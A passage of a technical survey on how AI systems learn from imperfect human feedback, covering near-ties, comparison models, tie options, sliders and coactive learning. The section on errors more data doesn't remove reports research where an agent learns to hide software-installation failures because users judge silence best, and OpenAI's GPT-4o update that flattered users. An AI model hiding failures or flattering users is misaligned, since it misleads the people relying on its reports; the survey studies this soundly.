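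For the lamp, the corresponding mistake is to assume too small a σ. In their simulations, He and colleagues cautiously started σ at 3, above the true value of 1.

Caution also makes learning worse when the learner chooses its own questions. In one simulation, comparisons were ten times as reliable as the learner assumed, and demonstrations were only a tenth as reliable. The learner therefore chose poor questions, and its results improved considerably when it used the correct β to choose questions.

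An estimated β also helped when Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected later rewards or paid too much attention to extreme ones. It didn't help when the simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and the learner did worse as their optimism grew. Treating a bias as noise can keep a learner from relying too much on people's feedback, but it doesn't reveal the direction of the bias.

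The researchers then tested seven real people. Estimating β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It did not hurt with comparisons, which people found easy. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with the simulations.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether noise only slows learning or can reverse it. They studied language models trained on tasks such as writing code. The model writes several answers to each question, an imperfect checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Unlike ABLUF, this method does not model the checker's mistakes.

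Everything depends on a quantity *J*, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and *S* the standard deviation of the rewards, Rad and colleagues find that on average *p* changes at the rate

−η · (*J* / *S*) · *p*²(1 − *p*)².

If *J* is positive, the model eventually stops giving wrong answers, however weak the signal. If *J* is 0, the model makes no systematic progress, and if *J* is negative, wrong answers eventually replace the right ones. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a small language model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative. The model went through the training tasks only twice, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of learning than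 about its final result.

The lamp fits this description if it receives 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise, and chooses only between the favourite and its neighbour. Then *J* is 0.35 when σ is 1 and 0.05 when σ is 3. Once wrong choices are rare, their share falls in proportion to 1/(*Jt*), where *t* is the training time, so the tolerant user's lamp takes about seven times as long to reach the same share. The 34-fold increase in judgements calculated earlier is larger because it allows for chance variation in individual answers, which the equation averages out.

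Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of answer are equally right, this training method concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. If a user approves lamp levels of 55% and 66% equally often, the equation suggests that the lamp would likewise drift towards the level it happened to choose more often at first, even if the user would prefer the other in a direct comparison.

These results assume that the learner averages over many answers. A large neural network may instead memorize them, including the mistakes. In *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026) trained networks on data after randomly changing 40% of the labels. As the densely connected networks memorized more of the faulty labels, they did worse on new data. The problem disappeared when the labels were correct. A lamp that treated every combination of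 date, time and weather as a separate state could make the same mistake, because it would have only one button press for each state and could not average.

### Rewards that barely differ

Users who approve near-optimal actions can also slow learning by giving almost the same reward to everything the agent is likely to do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Developers of language models often use people's comparisons to train a reward model to score answers, and then train the language model to score highly. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers it ranks correctly.

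Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues therefore also consider the reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary among answers that the language model is likely to give. If the variance is low, small changes to the language model hardly affect its average score, so the training method has little to follow. They prove that the time needed to improve the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

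(reward variance)^(−1/3).

A language model can learn more slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly than from a much less accurate one that spreads the scores of likely answers more widely. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

If a lamp uses approval rates as its reward and chooses equally often among levels of 55%, 66% (the user's favourite) and 77%, the reward variance is 0.028 for a user with σ = 1 and 0.0005 for a more tolerant user with σ = 3. The variance is 53 times smaller for the tolerant user, so the lower bound on training time is almost four times as high. A larger reward scale wouldn't solve the problem, because both users' approval rates already cover most of the range from 0 to 90% across all ten levels, but the tolerant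 user's rates hardly change near the favourite.

The same reward model can also distinguish between one agent's likely actions much better than between another's. A lamp that still tries every brightness level gets a clear signal from a tolerant user, because darkness gets far less approval than 66% brightness. Once the lamp stays between 55% and 77%, the signal almost disappears.

This is harmless if the levels really are almost equally good. It matters if the approvals hide a difference the user would care about, as with the robot's two routes. In that case, the robot may learn the difference too slowly to be useful, even from a reward model that ranks the routes correctly.

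### Errors that more data doesn't remove

A user who pressed buttons at random would give the lamp a *J* of 0. *J* falls below zero only if the user approves the worse option more often than the better one. Limited perception alone doesn't make people do this, but systematic error can.

In Solomon and colleagues' grid game, participants who watched the board they had just corrected recognised a worse policy only 42% of the time. If 101 people each had an independent 42% chance of being right, their majority vote would be right only about 5% of the time, and adding more people would make it less accurate. At 72.7%, the rate for participants who saw a more revealing board, the majority would almost always be right, and adding more people would help.

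Some systematic errors fade as the agent learns. For example, MacGlashan and colleagues observed that people praise an agent for improving. A learner that gives more weight to recent answers can recover from such errors, while one that weights all answers equally may take much longer.

Other errors last because the person never sees the relevant facts. Lang and colleagues analyse an agent that installs software while a user reads the log. The agent can install the software normally, so any error appears in the log, install it with a command that hides error messages, or skip the installation. If the log shows nothing, the user has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

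Suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1 to the user, a skipped installation 0, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2 because it is harder to repair. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the result at −0.2.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the user judges it |
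|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.2 | 0.52 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.2 |

Hiding errors is the worst choice, but the user judges it the best. With only a few comparisons, the learner might get the order of the user's judgements wrong by chance. With more, it reliably ranks hiding errors first. Lang and colleagues prove that when each situation always looks the same to the user, standard training favours whatever behaviour looks best to the user, whether or not it is best, even with unlimited comparisons. The agent would stop hiding errors only if the user believed that more than half of silent logs hid a failure.

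Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message, and a wary user assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to prove that it did the work by producing a long log that the user doesn't want.

A learner given the user's exact beliefs could correct for some of this. In four test cases with simulated users, Lang and colleagues found that a method that took the user's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three, while standard training never did. They attribute one of the three to luck. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the user whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The user's answers therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success, and collecting more answers cannot separate them.

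Lang and colleagues give ChatGPT as a practical example because people rate its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages it has read. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. It also concluded that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

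The company itself made this diagnosis afterward, and it didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The mechanism is still plausible, because someone who enjoys being agreed with may sincerely approve an answer and find out only later that it was bad advice. Millions of such ratings would measure very precisely what pleases people at the time they rate an answer.

OpenAI had also tested the update on a small share of users before the full release, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response, which was open to the same bias as the ratings used in training.

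## Asking for comparisons, ties and ratings

When users judge one light level at a time, a lenient user may approve both the best level and the next best, which hides the difference between them. If users instead see two levels and choose the better one, their leniency no longer matters.

The most precise user in the earlier threshold example has impressions that vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lamp needs about 1,300 approval judgements of each level to distinguish this user's favourite from a level 0.05 short of it. Thurstone's formula predicts that the same user will pick the favourite 96% of the time when comparing the two levels directly, and about ten comparisons are enough.

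Comparisons barely help when a user's impressions vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. When two options are nearly tied, that user picks the favourite only 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. The lamp then needs about 890 comparisons, almost as many as the 910 approvals of each level it would need otherwise. Comparing options therefore deals with tolerance but doesn't correct for imprecise perception.

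Asking for comparisons doesn't remove systematic error either. In Lang and colleagues' software example, a user comparing two logs would still prefer the agent that hid its errors.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most learners interpret comparisons with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each option a positive strength *w*, and the probability that a person picks A over B is A's share of the total:

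*P*(A over B) = *w*_A / (*w*_A + *w*_B).

If the strength is the exponential of a utility *u*, this becomes

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*_A − *u*_B))).

This is the formula that let a learner work out the size of a gap from people's error rate, with the reliability β absorbed into the scale of the utilities. It depends only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the result.

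*STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to short clips of a robot's movement. A neural network estimates the reward for each step, and a clip's utility is the sum of those rewards. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives to the person's actual choice.

For a single pair, the slope of this loss with respect to the gap is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the model's probability that A wins, and *y* is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. If people chose A 55 times out of 100, the slopes cancel when *p* is 0.55, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2. If one person judged the pair once and chose A, the slope never reaches zero, because *p* is always below 1. Training then keeps pushing the two scores apart until evidence from other pairs stops it or the run ends.

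When two options are nearly tied, the direction of that push is almost random. The pushes largely cancel out if the network sees many similar pairs, but a large network may instead memorise the label for each pair, as Schonfeld and Wisnia found with faulty labels.

### Simulating people who can't decide

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated people, because asking real ones about every design would cost too much. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of simulated teachers that are irrational in different ways, built to measure how well an algorithm learns from each. One of these teachers answers "equal" whenever the difference in reward between two clips is below a set size.

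That rule uses a sharp threshold, like the one in Luce's semiorders. Real people would sometimes pick a winner even when the gap was just below the threshold, and they would sometimes pick the wrong one.

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated users who make more mistakes as the rewards of two options get closer. Their method is for devices such as exoskeletons, where a person has to try each setting before saying whether it beats the last one. They scaled each simulated user's rewards from 0 to 1 and added a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each evaluation. The user then picked the option with the higher resulting value.

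| Gap in reward | Share of reversed answers |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 24% |
| 0.04 | 7.9% |
| 0.08 | 0.23% |
| 0.16 | less than one in 100 million |

This is Thurstone's model with a small *s*, so the simulated user makes nearly all its mistakes at near-ties. Park and Collins chose the value to have that effect, which means the table reflects an assumption rather than a measurement of people. They also left out slips, such as pressing the wrong button. A real person who slipped once in a hundred comparisons would make far more mistakes at a gap of 0.16 than this simulated user.

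Even so, learning to rank near-ties takes most of the comparisons. Park and Collins measured how many comparisons their method needed before it ranked 90% of new pairs correctly. It needed about 50 when all the gaps in the test were at least 0.08, and 413 when the test gave equal weight to smaller gaps. They also gave separate counts for each gap size, except for gaps between 0.02 and 0.04, where they couldn't reliably estimate when the method would reach 90%.

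At two minutes per comparison, 413 comparisons take almost 14 hours. After 1,000 comparisons, or 33 hours, the method's recommended setting was still 0.063 short of the best on average. Noisy answers were only part of the reason, since the method also had to learn how eight controls affected each user's body. But the recommended setting is itself near-optimal, so the user would find it hard to compare with a slightly better one.

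### Near-ties in language-model training

Many questions have several equally good answers. If someone asks a language model to name a European capital, "Rome" is as good as "Lisbon". Annotators who must choose between them decide by taste or at random, but a Bradley-Terry reward model still learns from each choice to score the chosen answer higher. A language model trained to maximise that score is then pushed towards one right answer over the other for no good reason.

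*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, has a subset called Ties for this problem. In the other five subsets, each question comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right one highest. A model that guesses passes 25% of the time. Questions in the Ties subset have several right answers, and the score combines two conditions:

1. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one.
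2. The margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread between the highest and lowest right answers.

Suppose a reward model scores three right answers 5, 3 and 2, and a wrong answer 1.9. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because the right answers' scores differ by up to 3 and the lowest is only 0.1 above the wrong answer's. A language model trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from one right answer to another than by correcting some of its mistakes. With scores of 5, 4.9, 4.8 and 1.9, the reward model would meet both conditions.

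The second condition follows from work such as that of Razin and colleagues, which *RewardBench 2* cites as a reason to examine the distribution of scores as well as accuracy. But the subset tests reward models on answers whose correctness is already known, so it can't show how often annotators face ties or how they respond to them. It also doesn't test near-ties between right answers, where a good reward model should give the slightly better answer a slightly higher score.

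*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which compares ways of judging answers, drops the ties subset of its test because it doesn't fit the evaluation setting. This removes 102 of the 1,865 cases. They are only about 5% of the test, but they account for a sixth of the official score, which averages the six subsets equally.

### "About equal" and "I don't know"

The simplest remedy is to let people decline to choose. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) model an answer as the person's true preference plus normally distributed error. They scale the preference so that it reaches 1 when the gap between the options is large enough for the person to express a strong preference. With three possible answers, the person chooses "About Equal" if the preference plus error is closer to 0 than to 1 or −1.

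The next table applies this to an error with a standard deviation of 0.35, estimated from trials with real users. For the forced choice, the same person is assumed to pick whichever option seems even slightly better.

| True preference | Forced choice: wrong | With a tie option: right | With a tie option: "About Equal" | With a tie option: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 83% | 4% |
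| 0.2 | 28% | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |

At a preference of 0.2, the tie option cuts wrong answers from 28% to 2%, but it also cuts right ones from 72% to 20%, so the learner gets fewer clear preferences, though a larger share of them are correct. The learner can still infer from an "About Equal" answer that the gap is probably small.

How much that is worth depends on how the learner uses it. The easy way is to count a tie as half a win for each option, so that *y* is 0.5 and training pulls the two scores together. This slightly misreads people who say "equal" because the gap is too small to mention. A more careful learner can add a threshold δ to the Bradley-Terry model, with *g* as the gap in A's favour:

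*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − *g*)), *P*(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + *g*)),

and a tie otherwise. Suppose a user picks 66% brightness in 31% of comparisons with 55%, picks 55% in 23%, and calls the rest equal. The learner can solve for both unknowns, which gives a gap of 0.2 and a threshold of 1. Counting ties as half-wins would put the gap at about 0.16.

In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, adding a tie option to a forced choice improved learning only slightly. The tie option's main advantage may be that people like it. Participants found the three-way choice easier than the slider Wilde and colleagues had proposed.

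The drawback of a tie option is that it brings back a threshold. A user who sees that 66% is slightly better, but doesn't think the difference worth mentioning, says "equal", and so does a user who can't see any difference. A forced choice would have separated them, because the first would keep choosing 66% while the second would guess. The tie option therefore helps with sensory error by keeping guesses out of the data, but it also hides some of the preferences that comparisons were meant to reveal.

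"I don't know" should mean that the person lacks the information to judge. A learner that treats it as "equal" would conclude that two robot routes are equally safe when the person only said they can't tell. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, suggest offering this answer to people who would otherwise respond arbitrarily. They propose that the learner then avoid the kinds of question that lead to it, but they leave this to future work. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, the person who declined to judge some pairs was rarely wrong about the rest, which suggests that at least some people can use the option well.

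### Sliders and dials

Wilde and colleagues replaced the three answers with a slider between the two options, marked in steps of a tenth, whose position shows how much better one option is. A slider can show that 66% beats 55% by a little and darkness by a lot. With only comparisons, the learner would have to infer the size of those differences from error rates.

One experiment used a simulated driving task with ten features and 71 sets of preferences, each tested at four levels of readiness to push the slider all the way. The measure was how closely the learned feature weights matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

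| How the learner chose its questions | Three answers | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| To minimise the worst-case loss | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| To gain the most information | 0.77 | 0.86 |

These are the results after 20 questions. The simulated users were much more precise than real ones, with an error of 0.1 instead of 0.35, so the gains are probably overstated. With an error of 0.35, a user whose true preference is 0.2 would put the slider between about −0.5 and 0.9 in 95% of answers.

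Two studies, with 18 and 14 human participants, used videos of a robot serving a drink. After ten questions, the learner predicted people's later answers significantly better if they had used the slider. But when participants watched the movement the robot had learned, they rated it about the same whichever form of question they had answered. Better knowledge of the weights made no clear difference to the choice of movement, perhaps because the task had few good movements that could be confused with each other. Participants had filled in a form about their preferences before they began, to encourage consistent answers, which may have made them more consistent than lamp users would be.

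Sliders address tolerance but not sensory error. A user who would accept both levels can still move the slider a little towards the better one, but a user who can't see which level is brighter can't judge the size of the difference. Jamieson and colleagues had already shown that numerical scores speed up the search among near-optimal settings by at most a constant factor.

Mikkola and colleagues go further and let the person set the best value directly. Their example is a molecule on a surface, with three coordinates for its position and three for its rotation. The expert adjusts one coordinate until the molecule looks right, while the others stay fixed. Mikkola and colleagues treat the answer as equivalent to infinitely many comparisons between the chosen value and every other value along that line. This saves a lot of work when there are many coordinates, since even six coordinates with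 ten values each give about 10¹² possible pairs.

The lamp has only one dial, so the method would make the user do the whole job, as QUERY did in He and colleagues' experiment. The setting would also depend on the dial's range, as it did in Sheffield and Copenhagen, and a learner would wrongly treat it as very strong evidence of a fixed preference. Mikkola and colleagues do note that if a person has no definite preference along a line, the best value may be unclear or vary at random. Their learner then remains uncertain about that coordinate.

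### Choosing which pairs to show

A learner can also avoid near-ties by asking about pairs that people can tell apart. But easy questions are often useless. Everyone prefers 66% brightness to darkness for reading, so the answer teaches the learner nothing. The learner should ask about pairs where it can't yet predict the person's preference but the person can still tell the options apart.

Information theory makes this exact. The *entropy* of an answer measures its unpredictability, from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even chance. A question's expected value to the learner is

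*I* = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(prediction),

where *H* is the entropy and the averages run over the utilities that the learner still considers possible. The first term is large when the learner is unsure of the answer. The second is large when the person would be unsure too, even if the learner knew their utilities exactly.

Suppose the lamp assigns equal probability to 55% and 66% being the user's favourite level, and that a level's utility falls with the square of its distance from the favourite. If the user would pick the favourite over its neighbour 55% of the time, asking the user to compare 55% and 66% yields 0.007 bits of information about which is the favourite. Asking about 33% and 88%, the distant pair that also helped with approvals, yields 0.16 bits, about 22 times as much. This is because the difference in utility between 33% and 88% is five times as large, whichever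 level is the favourite, so the user picks the one closer to the favourite 73% of the time.

As before, this works only if the user's tolerance is the same in both directions. For options with no order, such as four directions or two differently worded answers, there may be no distant pair that reveals anything about the close one.

Choosing questions well helps a fair amount. In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, it improved the match from 0.64 to 0.77 with three answers, slightly more than switching to a slider did. Park and Collins found that ranking 90% of pairs correctly took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with questions chosen for their information, and 413 with their own method. Their method picks the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about many other comparisons that the learner can't yet predict, and it helped most with small gaps. These results come from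 simulated users whose preferences follow smooth functions, which allows answers about one pair to settle another.

Luan and colleagues show that a comparison can be easy to make and still be misleading. To open a window, a robot arm first grasps the handle and then pulls it. When people compared clips from different moments of this task, they clearly preferred the later ones, which were closer to success, but their answers contained little information about how to grasp or pull. Luan and colleagues therefore choose pairs of clips from the same stage. Their program learns how easily the robot gets from one situation to another and groups situations that are close in this sense.

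The saving can be large in theory. One of their models has 100 stages with five possible actions in each. A learner needs at least about 3,800 error-free comparisons to rank all 500 combinations, but it can rank the five actions within every stage with 700. Luan and colleagues report higher success rates and faster learning than rival methods on tasks with several stages. Matching the stages makes the answers more relevant, but it may well produce more near-ties, because two ways of gripping the same handle are likely to be closer in quality than a grip and a finished job.

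### Corrections large enough to notice

A user could also tell the agent which way to change its action. Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, built an agent that learns from an ordinary reward while a person occasionally presses a button for more or less of an action, such as the force on a pendulum. They assume people can't distinguish actions closer together than some distance *d* and only correct larger errors.

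Each correction then moves the action by at least 2*d*. If the action is at a distance *e* from the best one, a move of 2*d* leaves it at a distance of |*e* − 2*d*|, which is smaller than *e* whenever *e* is larger than *d*. A correction of this size therefore always helps if the person follows the assumption. Its effect is also visible, which keeps the user from getting frustrated. Scholten and colleagues set *d* to an eighth of the action's range, so the smallest correction was a quarter of the range. The largest, for an agent that was very unsure of its policy, was three quarters.

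On three control problems, the agent learned faster than either an agent without human help or one that learned from corrections alone. Wrong corrections hardly slowed it, while the agent that relied only on corrections failed when more than 10% of them were wrong. Most of these corrections came from a program that compared the agent's action with that of a good policy and gave no correction when the difference was less than *d*, which matched the method's assumption perfectly. Three people also trained the agents, with similar results, though some seem to have stopped paying attention after an early success.

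Asking people only for large corrections deals with sensory error because they never have to be precise. The agent must then learn the rest of the task from the ordinary reward. In one test, the simulated trainer knew how to fly a lunar lander but not how to land it, and the agent learned to land by itself.

A lamp has no such reward. Suppose it moves two levels at a time and the user wants 55%. From 44%, pressing "brighter" takes it to 66%, and pressing "dimmer" takes it back. A user who tolerates a difference of one level would stop pressing and accept 44% or 66%. A fussier user would see the lamp jump back and forth past the level they want. Smaller steps near the end would fix this only for users who can see them.

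### Asking for a slight improvement

*Coactive learning* requires even less of people. The system offers an option, and the user replies with one that is somewhat better but needn't be the best. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) gives the example of a search engine that lists results A, B, C and D. If the user clicks B and D, they would probably have preferred a list that began with those two.

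They measure the quality of such feedback by the share α of the possible improvement that the user delivers:

*U*(reply) − *U*(offer) = α · (*U*(best) − *U*(offer)) − ξ.

The slack ξ is the amount by which the reply falls short of that share. Their basic algorithm describes each option by a list of features with weights, and after each reply it adds the features of the reply to the weights and subtracts those of the offer. They prove that the average loss after *T* rounds is at most

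(average ξ) / α + 2*R*‖*w*‖ / (α√*T*),

where *R* limits the size of the feature list and ‖*w*‖ is the size of the true weights. If users always deliver their share, the first term is zero or less, and the limit on the loss halves with every fourfold increase in rounds. The user never has to find the best option or give a number.

To check that people provide such feedback, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who each answered ten questions with Google. They moved the results that a student clicked to the top of the list, and five assessors judged how relevant each result was. The new list was better in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10%, and identical in most of the rest. The feedback was also accurate from students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order or with the top two swapped.

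In simulated web searches, the coactive algorithm learned more in 100 rounds than a comparison-based method did in about 28,000. The comparison method tries random changes and relies on the user to say whether they help, whereas a coactive user indicates a useful direction for the change. The coactive user does more work per round in this test, though in a search engine the clicks take no extra effort.

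Near-ties still matter here because they add slack. When the offer is poor, almost any change the user notices is an improvement. When the offer is only 0.03 short of the best, a user with an α of 0.5 has to find an improvement of 0.015. If they can't perceive differences that small, they will sometimes reply with something slightly worse. With an average slack of 0.01 and the same α, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss never falls below 0.02, however many rounds there are.

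Shivaswamy and Joachims saw this effect in their web-search simulation. When the simulated user judged results by noisy relevance ratings, the average loss levelled off above zero. The loss was slightly higher when the user searched through 25 results instead of 10. With more results, the user was more likely to pick one whose noisy rating was too high.

Asking users for improvements helps with their tolerance of near-optimal actions if they reply. But a satisfied lamp user has no reason to turn the brightness up from 55% to 66%, and the lamp's learning algorithm would treat the lack of a reply as evidence that 55% was the best level.

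### Checking feedback against the outcome

If a task has its own reliable reward, the learner can use it to find doubtful feedback. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, describes a method for this called REPaIR. It is meant for trainers who are wrong in particular situations, such as a person who doesn't know the limits of a robot's joints, or a camera that loses sight of an object behind the arm.

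REPaIR works in *episodes*, complete attempts at the task. For each action that received feedback, the program remembers the highest total reward of any episode that included it. It turns this into a trust value between 0 and 1:

*t* = (*R* − *R*_min) / (*R*_max − *R*_min)

for an approval, and 1 − *t* for a disapproval. *R* is the action's own highest total, and *R*_min and *R*_max are the lowest and highest of these totals over all actions. If trust is high, the program keeps the feedback. If it is very low, the program reverses the feedback, and otherwise it discards it.

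In simulation, an agent had to put four objects into one bin and two into another. The researchers made the feedback correct in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of situations. They added REPaIR to three algorithms, two based on TAMER and one on policy shaping, and compared each with versions of the original algorithm that trusted the trainer to different degrees. REPaIR did at least as well as most of these versions at every level of feedback quality, except with the TAMER-based algorithms when feedback was perfect. There it did significantly worse than half of the versions of one algorithm and 60% of the versions of the other, because it sometimes rejected good advice.

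REPaIR also did better on a real robot arm, with a camera system giving the feedback, but the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.44, five runs per method).

REPaIR does little about approval of near-optimal actions. In the bin task, finishing correctly earns 100 points and every other move loses 1, so the best possible total is 94. An agent that puts one object too many into a bin and takes it out again gets 92. If the trainer approves the needless move, and the lowest total is 0, the program gives the approval a trust score of 92/94, or 98%. That is above all the thresholds that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used, so the program keeps the approval. REPaIR finds feedback that leads to very bad outcomes, so it helps with systematic error and missing information. The agent also learns from the reward itself, and has to learn the 2-point difference from that.

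### When only good options are left

Suppose the lamp has ruled out every setting except 55% and 66%. One user can't tell the two apart. Another can and slightly prefers 66%, but is content with either. The table shows how each user would probably answer each form of question.

| Form of question | User who can't tell them apart | User who can, but accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | A guess | 66% |
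| Which is better, or are they equal? | "Equal" | "Equal" or 66% |
| Slider | A position near the middle, on either side | A position slightly towards 66% |
| 33% against 88% | A useful answer, if tolerance is symmetric | A useful answer, if tolerance is symmetric |
| Brighter or dimmer? | No press | Probably no press |
| Show me something better | No reply, or a random one | Probably no reply |

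A plain forced comparison works best for the tolerant user, but it produces the most noise when the user has trouble perceiving the difference between options. For that second user, only comparing a distant pair helps, and this depends on an assumption about the shape of their preferences. Methods that avoid near-ties save effort early on, when most pairs are easy, but they can't rank the last few options unless something connects those options to pairs the user can judge.

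The lamp may not need to rank the two levels. If a user reads under both and says they are equal, the lamp can choose the dimmer one, which gives a sixth less light and uses less electricity. A tie is useful here because the choice can then be based on something else. For the delivery robot with two routes, that would be the accident rate, which the robot's designer would have to measure.
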